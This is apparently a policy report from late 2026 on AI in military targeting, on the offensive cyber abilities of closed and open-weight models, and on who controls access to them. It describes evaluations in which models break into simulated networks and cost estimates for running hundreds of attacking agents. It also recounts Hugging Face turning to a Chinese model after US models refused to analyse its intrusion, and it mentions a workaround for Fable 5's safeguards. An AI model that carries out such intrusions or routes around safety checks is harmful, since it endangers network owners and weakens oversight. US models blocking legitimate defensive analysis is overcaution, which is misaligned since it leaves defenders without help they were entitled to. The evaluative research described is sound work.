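Claims about Project Maven suggest how little time a person might have to review each targeting decision. The admiral who then headed the US agency that runs Maven said in 2025 that the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. He also said that a team of 20 people using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people reviewed 1,000 decisions in an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision, but the two claims may describe different situations. Neither claim includes the share of decisions that were correct.

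Claude alone does not account for the speed. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, was already describing speed as the benefit of computer vision algorithms.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, American forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, an essay about the strike, puts the death toll at 175 to 180, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. The Intercept reports that 120 schoolchildren died, a figure that may be lower because it leaves out adults.

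Within days, news coverage focused on whether Claude had selected the school. The public evidence that it did is circumstantial. Claude was part of a system that helped choose targets in Iran, and the school was hit in the same campaign. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike, he said he didn't know, which is credible because the company can't see the military's prompts.

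Other explanations put more weight on people and old data. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The essay *Kill Chain* blames an "automated bureaucratic machinery" and treats the focus on Claude as a distraction from it.

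These explanations can all be true at once. In a hypothetical case, a database lists a building as a barracks because nobody has updated the entry for ten years. A vision program confirms that a building stands at those coordinates. A language model then writes a summary that repeats the word "barracks" without the date of the entry, and an officer with a hundred summaries to read approves the strike. The false information came from the database, but the model left out the date, which might have made the officer suspicious, and the officer could have asked for a recent photograph. An investigator with only the ruined building and the database entry would blame old intelligence, but might blame the model after also seeing the summary.

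A model could instead have warned the officer if it had compared the entry with recent images or with a school's own web page. So even if officials prove that the intelligence was out of date, that won't show whether AI made the error more likely or merely failed to prevent it.

Khlaaf acknowledged in an August interview with Democracy Now! that the cause of the Minab strike was still unclear. She argued that militaries often use AI systems to "launder accountability". Uncertainty over one strike can't establish that militaries intend this, but it does have the effect she describes, since nine months later nobody outside the government could say who or what was responsible.

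### A strike in Iraq

An older, smaller case shows the most about the military's own records. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Moore said that month that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. He was standing a few metres from a parked car when a strike hit it.

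When Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake, Central Command first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point". It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, because investigators who could not tell whether the strike was one of the AI-assisted ones were unlikely to find signs of AI.

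Central Command's written answer was about computer vision in a single strike, so it is not evidence about Claude or any other general-purpose model. Many people have since read it more broadly. Academics at Newcastle University (2026), for example, wrote that the US military has no way of knowing whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. The answer does suggest a wider weakness in the records. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and reports that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

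A language model's mistake can be easier to trace when the original text survives. Khlaaf cites an Associated Press investigation into Israeli forces' use of a model to translate intercepted Arabic. The model translated a word for a payment as "payload", and the error put people on a target list before someone caught it. An investigator could identify the error by comparing the Arabic with the translation, but no such comparison is possible when a model has produced a ranking from hundreds of reports.

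### Chinese military use of open-weight models

An army can use an open-weight model without a contract with its developer. In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military model called ChatBIT from an early version of Meta's Llama. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about military matters and claimed that it was about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had little power to enforce them on a model that anyone could download. The researchers used only about 100,000 military dialogues to adapt the model. They did not disclose whether the army had put ChatBIT into service, and the case does not show that they obtained a useful weapon.

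By 2025 Chinese developers had strong open-weight models. In October of that year Reuters examined patents, research papers and procurement records and found about a dozen army tenders that mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's technology, though arms makers have an obvious reason to associate their products with a popular model. The tenders are better evidence than laboratory papers because they show that military units wanted to buy systems built on DeepSeek, but they don't show that suppliers delivered those systems or that the systems worked.

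The firmer evidence for 2026 concerns hacking. Hunt.io found logs of a campaign that used DeepSeek-v4-pro. Unlike tenders, the logs record actual use, but they don't show that the operators belonged to the Chinese army.

If China's armed forces run these models on their own computers, a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon could not arise in the same form. A developer could refuse to supply the next version, but it could not withdraw a model they already have.

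### The campaigners' case

*Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a 2026 visual project the AI Now Institute made with Airwars, shows the steps of an AI-assisted attack. It uses a fictitious kill chain because real systems are secret. Its main finding, as Khlaaf explained to Democracy Now!, is that such an attack relies on a series of algorithms, some old and some new, rather than a single "killer robot", and that errors pass from one algorithm to another.

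Small error rates can add up over such a chain, as they do over the steps of an exploit. A later step may catch an earlier error, or it may hide the error, as in the barracks example. Because the project uses an invented chain, it can show how failures happen but not how often.

Khlaaf also argues that an autonomous weapon differs little in practice from a system that only advises people, because people rely too much on computers. Human Rights Watch also warned about this tendency, known as automation bias. If she is right, Anthropic's refusal to allow autonomous weapons protected fewer people than it appeared to, since Claude could still recommend targets to a hurried officer.

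Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, written with the Dutch peace organisation PAX, surveys companies' military contracts, including those of chip and hardware makers such as Nvidia, AMD, Cisco and IBM. It concludes that the technology and arms industries are merging, that companies have abandoned their own ethical limits, and that AI decision support makes meaningful human control impossible. PAX calls on states to ensure that algorithms don't make life-and-death decisions.

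Contracts are good evidence for the first of these conclusions. The second also has support, since OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024 and Google reversed a similar ban a year later. Anthropic is a partial exception because it gave up most of its limits but lost its Pentagon business over the two it kept. Testing the claim about human control requires evidence that contracts can't provide, such as records of how long officers spend on a recommendation and how often they reject one.

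Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare*, published on 16 June 2026, makes the most far-reaching demands. More than 200 organisations supported it, according to Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains*. The signatories rely on press investigations, official statements and earlier legal work, and did not test any system themselves. They argue that AI-driven targeting is too fast, and its data too unreliable, for armed forces to respect three basic rules of war: distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions such as verifying a target.

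The signatories want companies to stop supplying armed forces that may be violating international law. They want states to stop using AI in targeting, stop exporting AI for military decisions until there is real accountability, and disclose how they use it now. They say neither human approval nor built-in safeguards can currently solve the problem. Amnesty wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their policies, and only OpenAI had answered when the statement appeared.

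The signatories' demand for disclosure has the strongest support, because the Minab and Iraq cases show how little the public can learn without it. The argument for a complete halt depends on the claim that no procedure could make these tools safe enough. The recorded failures don't prove this, because they are consistent with bad procedures that an army could in principle correct, such as checking too quickly or relying on old entries. The signatories would answer that armies adopt AI to go faster and so won't accept checks that slow them down.

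### Speed and precision

The Pentagon responds that AI helps officers make better decisions sooner. Cooper said that these tools can do in seconds work that took hours or days, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The tools could plausibly save civilians too. A commander who learns quickly that a missile launcher is on an empty road can attack it there, before it reaches a town. Analysts could spend less time reading and more time verifying, and software can compare far more photographs and reports than a person can.

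Whether speed has this effect depends on whether an army uses the time it saves to check each target more thoroughly or to attack more targets. Airwars found that the first days of bombing in Iran hit far more sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign, which suggests that at least some of the time went into attacking more targets. Showing that AI improves precision would require comparing civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without it, and Cooper offered no such comparison.

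In the AI Now Institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*, Khlaaf calls speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting" because the models are so inaccurate. She told Democracy Now! that systems that are 30–60% accurate are not very different from indiscriminate targeting. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts where the weather abruptly changes the landscape.

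These figures measure what an algorithm suggests, not what an army attacks. If a vision program marks ten objects and three are real launchers, analysts who check all ten carefully could produce an accurate list sooner than if they had searched the whole desert. If they check only briefly, most of what they attack could be something else. A vision program's accuracy in the desert is also no evidence of how well a language model summarises a report. Khlaaf's criticism is therefore strongest where detection is weak and armies have very little time for review, and the reported pace in Iran makes that combination a serious possibility.

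### Why records rarely identify the cause

In the cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026, investigators could often work from the developer's logs or from files the attackers had left exposed. Records of military use are divided among the developer, contractors and the armed forces. Anthropic knows how it built Claude Gov but not what the Pentagon asked it. The version the Pentagon used gave prompts a risk score, according to the district court, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Contractors such as Palantir know how they connected the model to other software. The armed forces have the intelligence and the orders, and keep most of both secret.

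Even the armed forces may not have kept records linking AI outputs to particular strikes. The US agency that runs Project Maven has created a standard label for intelligence products generated by AI. The label would help investigators only if it stayed with the information as analysts copied it into a target file, an officer summarised the file and a commander approved the attack. Central Command's answer about al-Rawi suggests that in 2024 the link between AI output and strike was lost at some point in this process.

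A complete record would show that a model recommended a building and an officer approved it, but not whether the officer would have chosen the same building without the model. To isolate the model's effect, investigators could give experienced officers the original files without the model's summary and see which targets they chose. They could also run the same files through the model again, and then through a different model, to see whether the recommendation changed.

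Such a test for the Iran campaign would need the version of Claude that the Pentagon was using in February, the exact instructions and files it received, and the other parts of Maven as they were then. Anthropic presumably still has the model. The Pentagon has removed it from its systems, and only the Pentagon and its contractors could know whether they kept the rest.

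## How concentrated offensive AI capability is

The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, so other American companies must have had models good enough for its intelligence work. It is harder to tell whether a few companies hold most of the world's offensive AI capability, because four things can be concentrated: the ability to train the strongest models, the models, permission to use their cyber functions, and the money to run many agents at once. A customer of Claude Fable 5 uses the same model as a customer of Mythos 5 but lacks permission to hack with it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs no permission but may not be able to pay for the computers to run hundreds of copies.

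### Training the strongest models

Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which large technology companies and well-funded start-ups can afford but criminal gangs and university departments can't. Developers rarely disclose what a model cost, so the number of companies that have built a leading model is a better guide to how concentrated the capability is than their budgets are.

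Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026) gives a rough count of the companies able to train a model that can carry out part of an attack. The American consulting firm tested 18 models from ten companies, five American and five Chinese. Every company had at least one model that broke into the test network on its own. The ability therefore extends well beyond Anthropic and OpenAI.

Far fewer companies can train the best models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are the only models publicly known to have completed AISI's Zero Energy range. Claude Mythos 5 failed to complete it, but that model dates from June and Anthropic has since trained stronger ones, so OpenAI may not be the only company with a model that can.

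### How far open-weight models trail

AISI measures the lag of open-weight models by finding an earlier closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) that performs about equally well and counting the months between their releases. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The table adds AISI's newest comparison, from December. All three open-weight models are Chinese.

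| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cyber range (The Last Ones) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Three newer cyber ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4½ months |

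The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. It found the model's cyber skills close to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The two-month difference is too small to show whether the developer, Z.ai, put extra effort into security. In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind in overall ability.

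A model a few months behind the leader can be much less capable. In AISI's earlier tests, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader's (2^(−4/4.7)), and a model seven months behind about 36% as long. The gap is even wider when the leaders improve suddenly, as they did in spring 2026.

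Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, had not made that jump. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The American models ran code of their choice in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, where it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

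Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held" while the level of skill that anyone can download has risen. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed an attack on a simulated small company network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Kimi refused none of the tasks.

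Both versions of the network had up-to-date defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, but no staff or AI system to respond to an attack. AISI had also planted a route to the target. Neither model completed Zero Energy in 12 attempts. Faisal (2026) adds in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that so few attempts can't rule out modest differences between the models, and that AISI did not test exploit development.

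In April 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge forecast that open-weight models would match Mythos within a year. On simulated networks this happened about four months before the deadline, assuming Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview. Anthropic found it modestly better on cyber tasks. The best evidence on writing exploits is Anthropic's claim in September that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, had Mythos-class hacking abilities and weak safeguards (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if people think open models are dangerous. But it also has a reason not to make this claim, which implies that a free product rivals one that Anthropic restricts.

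The lag seems to extend to military work. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes tests on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks, in which open-weight models typically scored between Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models and its Mythos-class ones. These results come from a single company comparing its own models with its competitors'.

### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen's index compares more models than AISI's published tests, but on fewer tasks. It averages two scores. The first measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled programs without the source code, using one planted flaw and one real one. The second measures how far the model gets through an intrusion into a defended Windows network, with and without a stolen password. Booz Allen checked each claimed success against the network's logs. The table gives some of the September results.

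| Model | Finding flaws | Carrying out an intrusion | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 34 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 |

Anthropic had a large lead in September, and the best Chinese models were not far behind the other American ones. Booz Allen's (2026) update of 28 October covered 30 models and placed three at the highest level of autonomy. Claude Opus 5 had taken first place, and American models held nine of the top ten places. The Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, which users can run on their own computers, was seventh. It raised the best Chinese score for carrying out an intrusion from 47 to 70, compared with 86 for the best American model. American models remained clearly better at finding flaws.

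The ranking reflects what each model was permitted to do as well as its skill. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks where Booz Allen had no privileged account, so their scores may understate what they could do for a user with one.

Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 in Booz Allen's ranking, but it rivalled Mythos once the firm connected it to an attack harness, software that gives a model hacking tools and memory and helps it recover from mistakes. This is Booz Allen's most important finding, and it weakens the firm's own ranking. If inexpensive software can improve a model that much, a lead in models alone gives little protection. Booz Allen suspects that Chinese and open-weight models would gain as much, but it had not tested them with such software.

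Booz Allen sells cyber services and published the index alongside a new product for disrupting autonomous attacks, as The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out. The company therefore has a reason to present the danger as widespread and urgent. In September it forecast that most models would be able to complete a whole intrusion within six months, or by about March 2027.

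### What small models can recognise

The security company AISLE makes a stronger claim, that small, cheap models already have much of the skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort extracted the relevant code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased in April and gave it to a range of models. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, in which a program copies more data into a space than will fit. The smallest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, cost $0.11 per million tokens.

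The models' results differed on a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD. gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem, while Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, incorrectly classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

Fort later gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only gpt-oss-120b recognised every time that the flaw was gone. Three of the others, including gpt-oss-20b, reported a flaw every time. A model that called all code vulnerable would have passed the original FreeBSD test, so the eight correct answers are weak evidence that these models can tell vulnerable code from safe code.

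This weakness matters much more when a model has to search a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code), one of which has a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound functions will report about 500 problems, only one of them real. If someone gives the model only the flawed function, they have already ruled out the other 9,999 for it.

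The model also needs information about where a function's data comes from. A missing length check is harmless if the program itself always supplies short text, but dangerous if a stranger on the internet can supply the text. In a large program, the code that shows the source may be several files away. Fort included this information in the prompt, which described the FreeBSD function as handling data from the network, including the relevant length.

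In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, which also sells security tools, tested several models with less help than AISLE gave. None found the flaw when given the entire file. When given only the function, they came closer, but none identified the main problem reliably. Semgrep concludes that AISLE's models succeeded because their prompts described the flaw too precisely. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* makes the same criticism.

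Exploiting a flaw takes further skills. For FreeBSD, the full attack was more than three times the size of the space the flaw exposed, so Mythos Preview split it across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this when Fort described the problem. Several proposed other solutions that looked plausible, but Fort did not run them. He states that the experiments don't show open models finding and exploiting a flaw from start to finish.

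AISLE's record with real software is better support for its view that the surrounding system matters more than the model. AISLE reports finding more than 200 publicly catalogued flaws with widely available models or ones derived from open-source models. It profits from this conclusion, but outsiders can check the catalogue. Its success, like Booz Allen's experiment with Sonnet, suggests that good software and experienced staff can partly substitute for a leading model's ability. Such expertise is also scarce, though a different set of organisations has it.

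### Who has permission

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave the model to more than 40 organisations to scan and secure their own code and open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* names the eleven that joined Project Glasswing: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Members had to use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic promised to share what members learned. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Access was very concentrated at that point, since most of the eleven are among the world's largest technology companies.

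Mythos 5, released in June, is available to approved security organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and government partners, according to Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. The US government also has some control over access. Martin reports that in June it used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. Britain's AISI has nevertheless published tests of Mythos 5, so the order probably had exceptions or did not last.

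OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has more tiers of access. Under the terms OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) set out on 22 June, most approved defenders use GPT-5.5. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber goes only to verified defenders whose authorised work requires it, with closer monitoring and review. The announcement names 28 companies, including Cisco, IBM and Cloudflare, that can build GPT-5.5 into security products. The companies' customers benefit from the model but can't use it directly.

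OpenAI had also made arrangements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions within the previous month. More than 30 open-source projects had signed up for help with repairs. OpenAI does not say how many members Trusted Access has, but by June its scanning tool had examined more than 30,000 codebases. Far more organisations therefore get some protection from these models than are allowed to direct them.

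Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 only briefly. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Vetted security partners examined the model during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter them for almost any purpose.

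Developers' staff have the most exclusive access. Before release, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview internally and with a smaller group of outsiders than got access in April. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. AISI calculates the four-to-seven-month lag of open-weight models from release dates, so an outsider with the best open-weight model is even further behind developers' internal models.

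### The price of a large attack

Heidy Khlaaf has argued that only a few companies or states could afford an attack on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved about 700 agents. Published test costs allow a rough check of this claim. AISI calculated the cost of a 100-million-token cyber-range run at the developers' advertised prices and reported the median cost of a Zero Energy run with OpenAI's newest models. The last column multiplies each cost by 700.

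| Model and task | One run | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 100 million tokens | $1.19 | about $830 |
| GLM-5.2, 100 million tokens | $46 | about $32,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 100 million tokens | $85 | about $60,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median Zero Energy run | $168 | about $118,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, median Zero Energy run | $429 | about $300,000 |

OpenAI let some of its agents reason for far longer than its products allow, so the real intrusion may have used much more computation per agent. At ten times these amounts, the total would be between about $8,300 and $3 million. A medium-sized company or a successful ransomware gang could afford most of that range. Khlaaf's argument therefore doesn't hold as a claim about running costs at current prices.

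The lowest cost figures are also the least realistic. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far on The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 700 agents that all fail at the same step achieve no more than one does. A company might also notice a customer running 700 hacking agents through its service. An attacker could avoid this by running an open-weight model privately, but would then have to buy or rent enough chips, and these prices don't show how much that would cost.

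Each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42, but failed attempts also cost money. If each failure cost the same, the total cost per success was about $140 on the easier network, where three of ten attempts succeeded, and $420 on the harder one, where one of ten did. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the similar attack on The Last Ones.

Khlaaf's argument is stronger if it is about the whole cost of creating such an attack. No criminal could have rented OpenAI's unreleased research model, and few organisations could have trained one. But an attacker rarely needs 700 agents. The operation against Taiwan used no more than eight at a time, and OpenAI had so many because it was running a large test, not because Hugging Face's defences required it.

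### How long each advantage lasts

The cost of running agents is already a weak barrier to attackers, and restricting access to a model is a strong one only while no open-weight model can do the same work. An attacker who was refused access to Mythos 5 by Anthropic in June could by November download a model that performed about as well on AISI's networks. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027. Those would include the abilities that let the Astra models complete Zero Energy.

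The leading AI companies have kept their overall lead much longer than they have kept any particular ability to themselves. In AISI's tests the most capable model has always been a closed one, because these companies kept advancing while others caught up with their earlier work. The cost of training makes this lead the most durable form of concentration, though export controls, cheaper training methods or slower progress by the leading companies could change it.

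The open-weight lag is short partly because a few Chinese companies choose to publish their best models. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek could each keep its next model private, and Z.ai's two-week delay suggests it has at least considered the risk. If all three did so, the lag could grow quickly even if Chinese developers kept improving at the same rate. Models they have already published would remain available.

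## The dispute over leaving these capabilities with a few firms

About seven months passed between Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Defenders of restriction think software owners badly needed that time. Critics object that a few companies decided who would benefit from it. Some critics also expect open models to give better protection in the long run.

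### Restricting access to buy time

Very few users of a general-purpose model want to attack anyone, but a popular model can still have a dangerous number of attackers among its users. If one user in a million wanted to break into other people's systems, a model with 200 million users would help 200 attackers. A programme limited to 100 vetted organisations might help none, and the model's developer could watch each member closely.

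Restriction also delays attackers while owners repair their software. The average gap between the disclosure of a flaw and a confirmed exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. These figures cover only flaws that have a known exploit, so they overstate the speed of attack on flaws in general. Many owners still install patches far too slowly. Only 15% of the 150 organisations in a survey of industrial equipment operators, cited by IAPS, did so at least once a month. A water company that patches every three months could complete two rounds of repairs in seven months.

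IAPS expected Chinese models to match Mythos by November 2026. That forecast was about right for attacks on simulated networks. IAPS wants the United States to keep its export controls on computing power to prolong the American lead.

The delay helps only if defenders use it. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme at the Aspen Institute, argues that defenders are now slowed less by finding flaws than by confirming them, writing repairs and getting owners to install them. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that the fight over access may divert money and attention from this work. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the government's main cybersecurity agency in 2027. That is a good argument against the cut but a weaker one against restricting access, because a government can limit access to a model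 and still pay for repairs.

Trump attempts both in his executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order creates a scheme for early government access to new models and a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

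When a developer restricts access to a model, it chooses who gets the head start. IAPS noted that Project Glasswing appeared to leave out Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, which make equipment that controls power grids and factories. Cost was the problem for volunteers who maintain open-source software, because Mythos Preview was about five times as expensive to run as Claude Opus 4.6. IAPS recommends keeping access restricted but widening it, with a separate programme for industrial equipment and public money for open-source projects.

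### Firms as judges of their own danger

Anthropic built Mythos Preview, sells the technology, told the public how dangerous the model was and chose who would get early protection. This gives the company a reason to exaggerate the danger and to favour its partners. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that AI companies use the language of national security as "a cover" for gaining more power and funding. If these companies come to seem what the institute calls "too strategically important to fail", any demand for accountability can look like a threat to the national interest. PauseAI's *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet* calls Project Glasswing "damage control for a crisis they manufactured".

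Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, treats the complaint as a question of competition law. US law forbids competitors from combining to restrain trade, and exchanging information can be enough to break it. With Mythos Preview, Google could secure its browser before smaller rivals had the same chance, and CrowdStrike gained a similar advantage over smaller security companies. Singh warns of a risk but does not conclude that Project Glasswing broke the law. Singh proposes a review by the Department of Justice, which can advise companies on a joint plan in advance and did so quickly for medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic. The review could restrict members to sharing only security information, without giving anyone else access to the model.

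Singh also recalls that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as potentially too dangerous, and that the predicted large-scale harm did not occur. This precedent is a weak guide to Mythos Preview, because AISI and XBOW found a substantial advance in their own tests. But outside tests of a model's capabilities can't determine who should have access to it, and Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies were critical enough to join.

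A government that relies on an AI company for its defence may hesitate to regulate it. In the United States, a company's leverage over the government has clear limits. The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's tools, and in June a single letter from the Commerce Department led the company to withdraw its two best models. Most other governments have no such power over a leading developer.

### Smaller companies and middle powers

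Middle powers such as Canada, Germany and South Korea have considerable influence but rely largely on the United States or China for the most capable models. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a February 2026 research paper from the British institute Chatham House, argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which would let a country influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests.

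Middle powers saw a practical example four months later, when the Commerce Department's letter barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. The loss set back allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that European officials were frustrated that they now depended on decisions in Washington. American officials had also worried that Mythos had reached partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, so a hospital in Spain could lose a defensive tool because of suspicions about a company in another country.

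OpenAI's arrangements with Australia, Japan and other governments widen access, but they can't protect those governments from an American export order. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. They could, for example, share the cost of a model that none of them could afford alone. Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute doubt that more supply and demand would be enough in Europe, because its AI market is so entangled with the dominant American companies. A European model that ran on American chips in an American company's data centre would remove only part of the dependence.

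Smaller companies inside the United States have a similar problem. A security start-up outside Project Glasswing had to wait for the company that supplied its competitors to grant it access, and it lacked a government's bargaining power.

### The case for open weights

A company or country that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer or the U.S. government decides. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) says that open models spread control of the market beyond a few large developers and let users keep their data to themselves. The Stimson Center adds that people in all but the richest countries can adapt open models cheaply to their own languages and needs. It expects these countries to adopt Chinese models if the United States stops producing good open ones.

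The Stimson Center also argues that openness improves safety, because a large community can spot faults that one company would miss. This argument is stronger for ordinary software than for models, because a programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Outsiders can still test and retrain an open model more freely than a closed one.

The main objection is that a developer can't take back a model it has published. In June Anthropic blocked a newly reported way around Fable 5's safeguards within weeks by adding a filter on its own servers. Z.ai could not do the same for copies of GLM-5.2 on other people's computers. NTIA cites the French company Mistral, which released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network designed so that no single party can control it. Deleting such a model from a popular website would hardly affect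 its availability.

In July 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. It advised officials to ask how much danger an open model adds beyond what is already available. By that standard, the first open model with a dangerous skill matters far more than the fifth. NTIA also warned that the evidence for restricting a model might appear only after someone had released a similar one. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits that warning, since AISI published its comparison of the model with Mythos 5 after Moonshot had released the weights.

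The two sides are closer than their language suggests. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview, the first model of its kind, and IAPS assumes that others will catch up within months. They disagree mainly about what a government should do, and how much power the companies should have, until that happens.

### Hugging Face's Chinese model

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading American models. This meant submitting the real attack commands, the exploit code and traces of the system that had controlled the intrusion. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish responding to an attack from launching one. Hugging Face then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2. The company wrote that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" (Sherman,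 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

Sherman argues that a US ban on Chinese models would have left an American company with only the tools that refused to help. Sherman accepts that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, and asks policymakers to judge models by what they do in particular situations instead of by country of origin.

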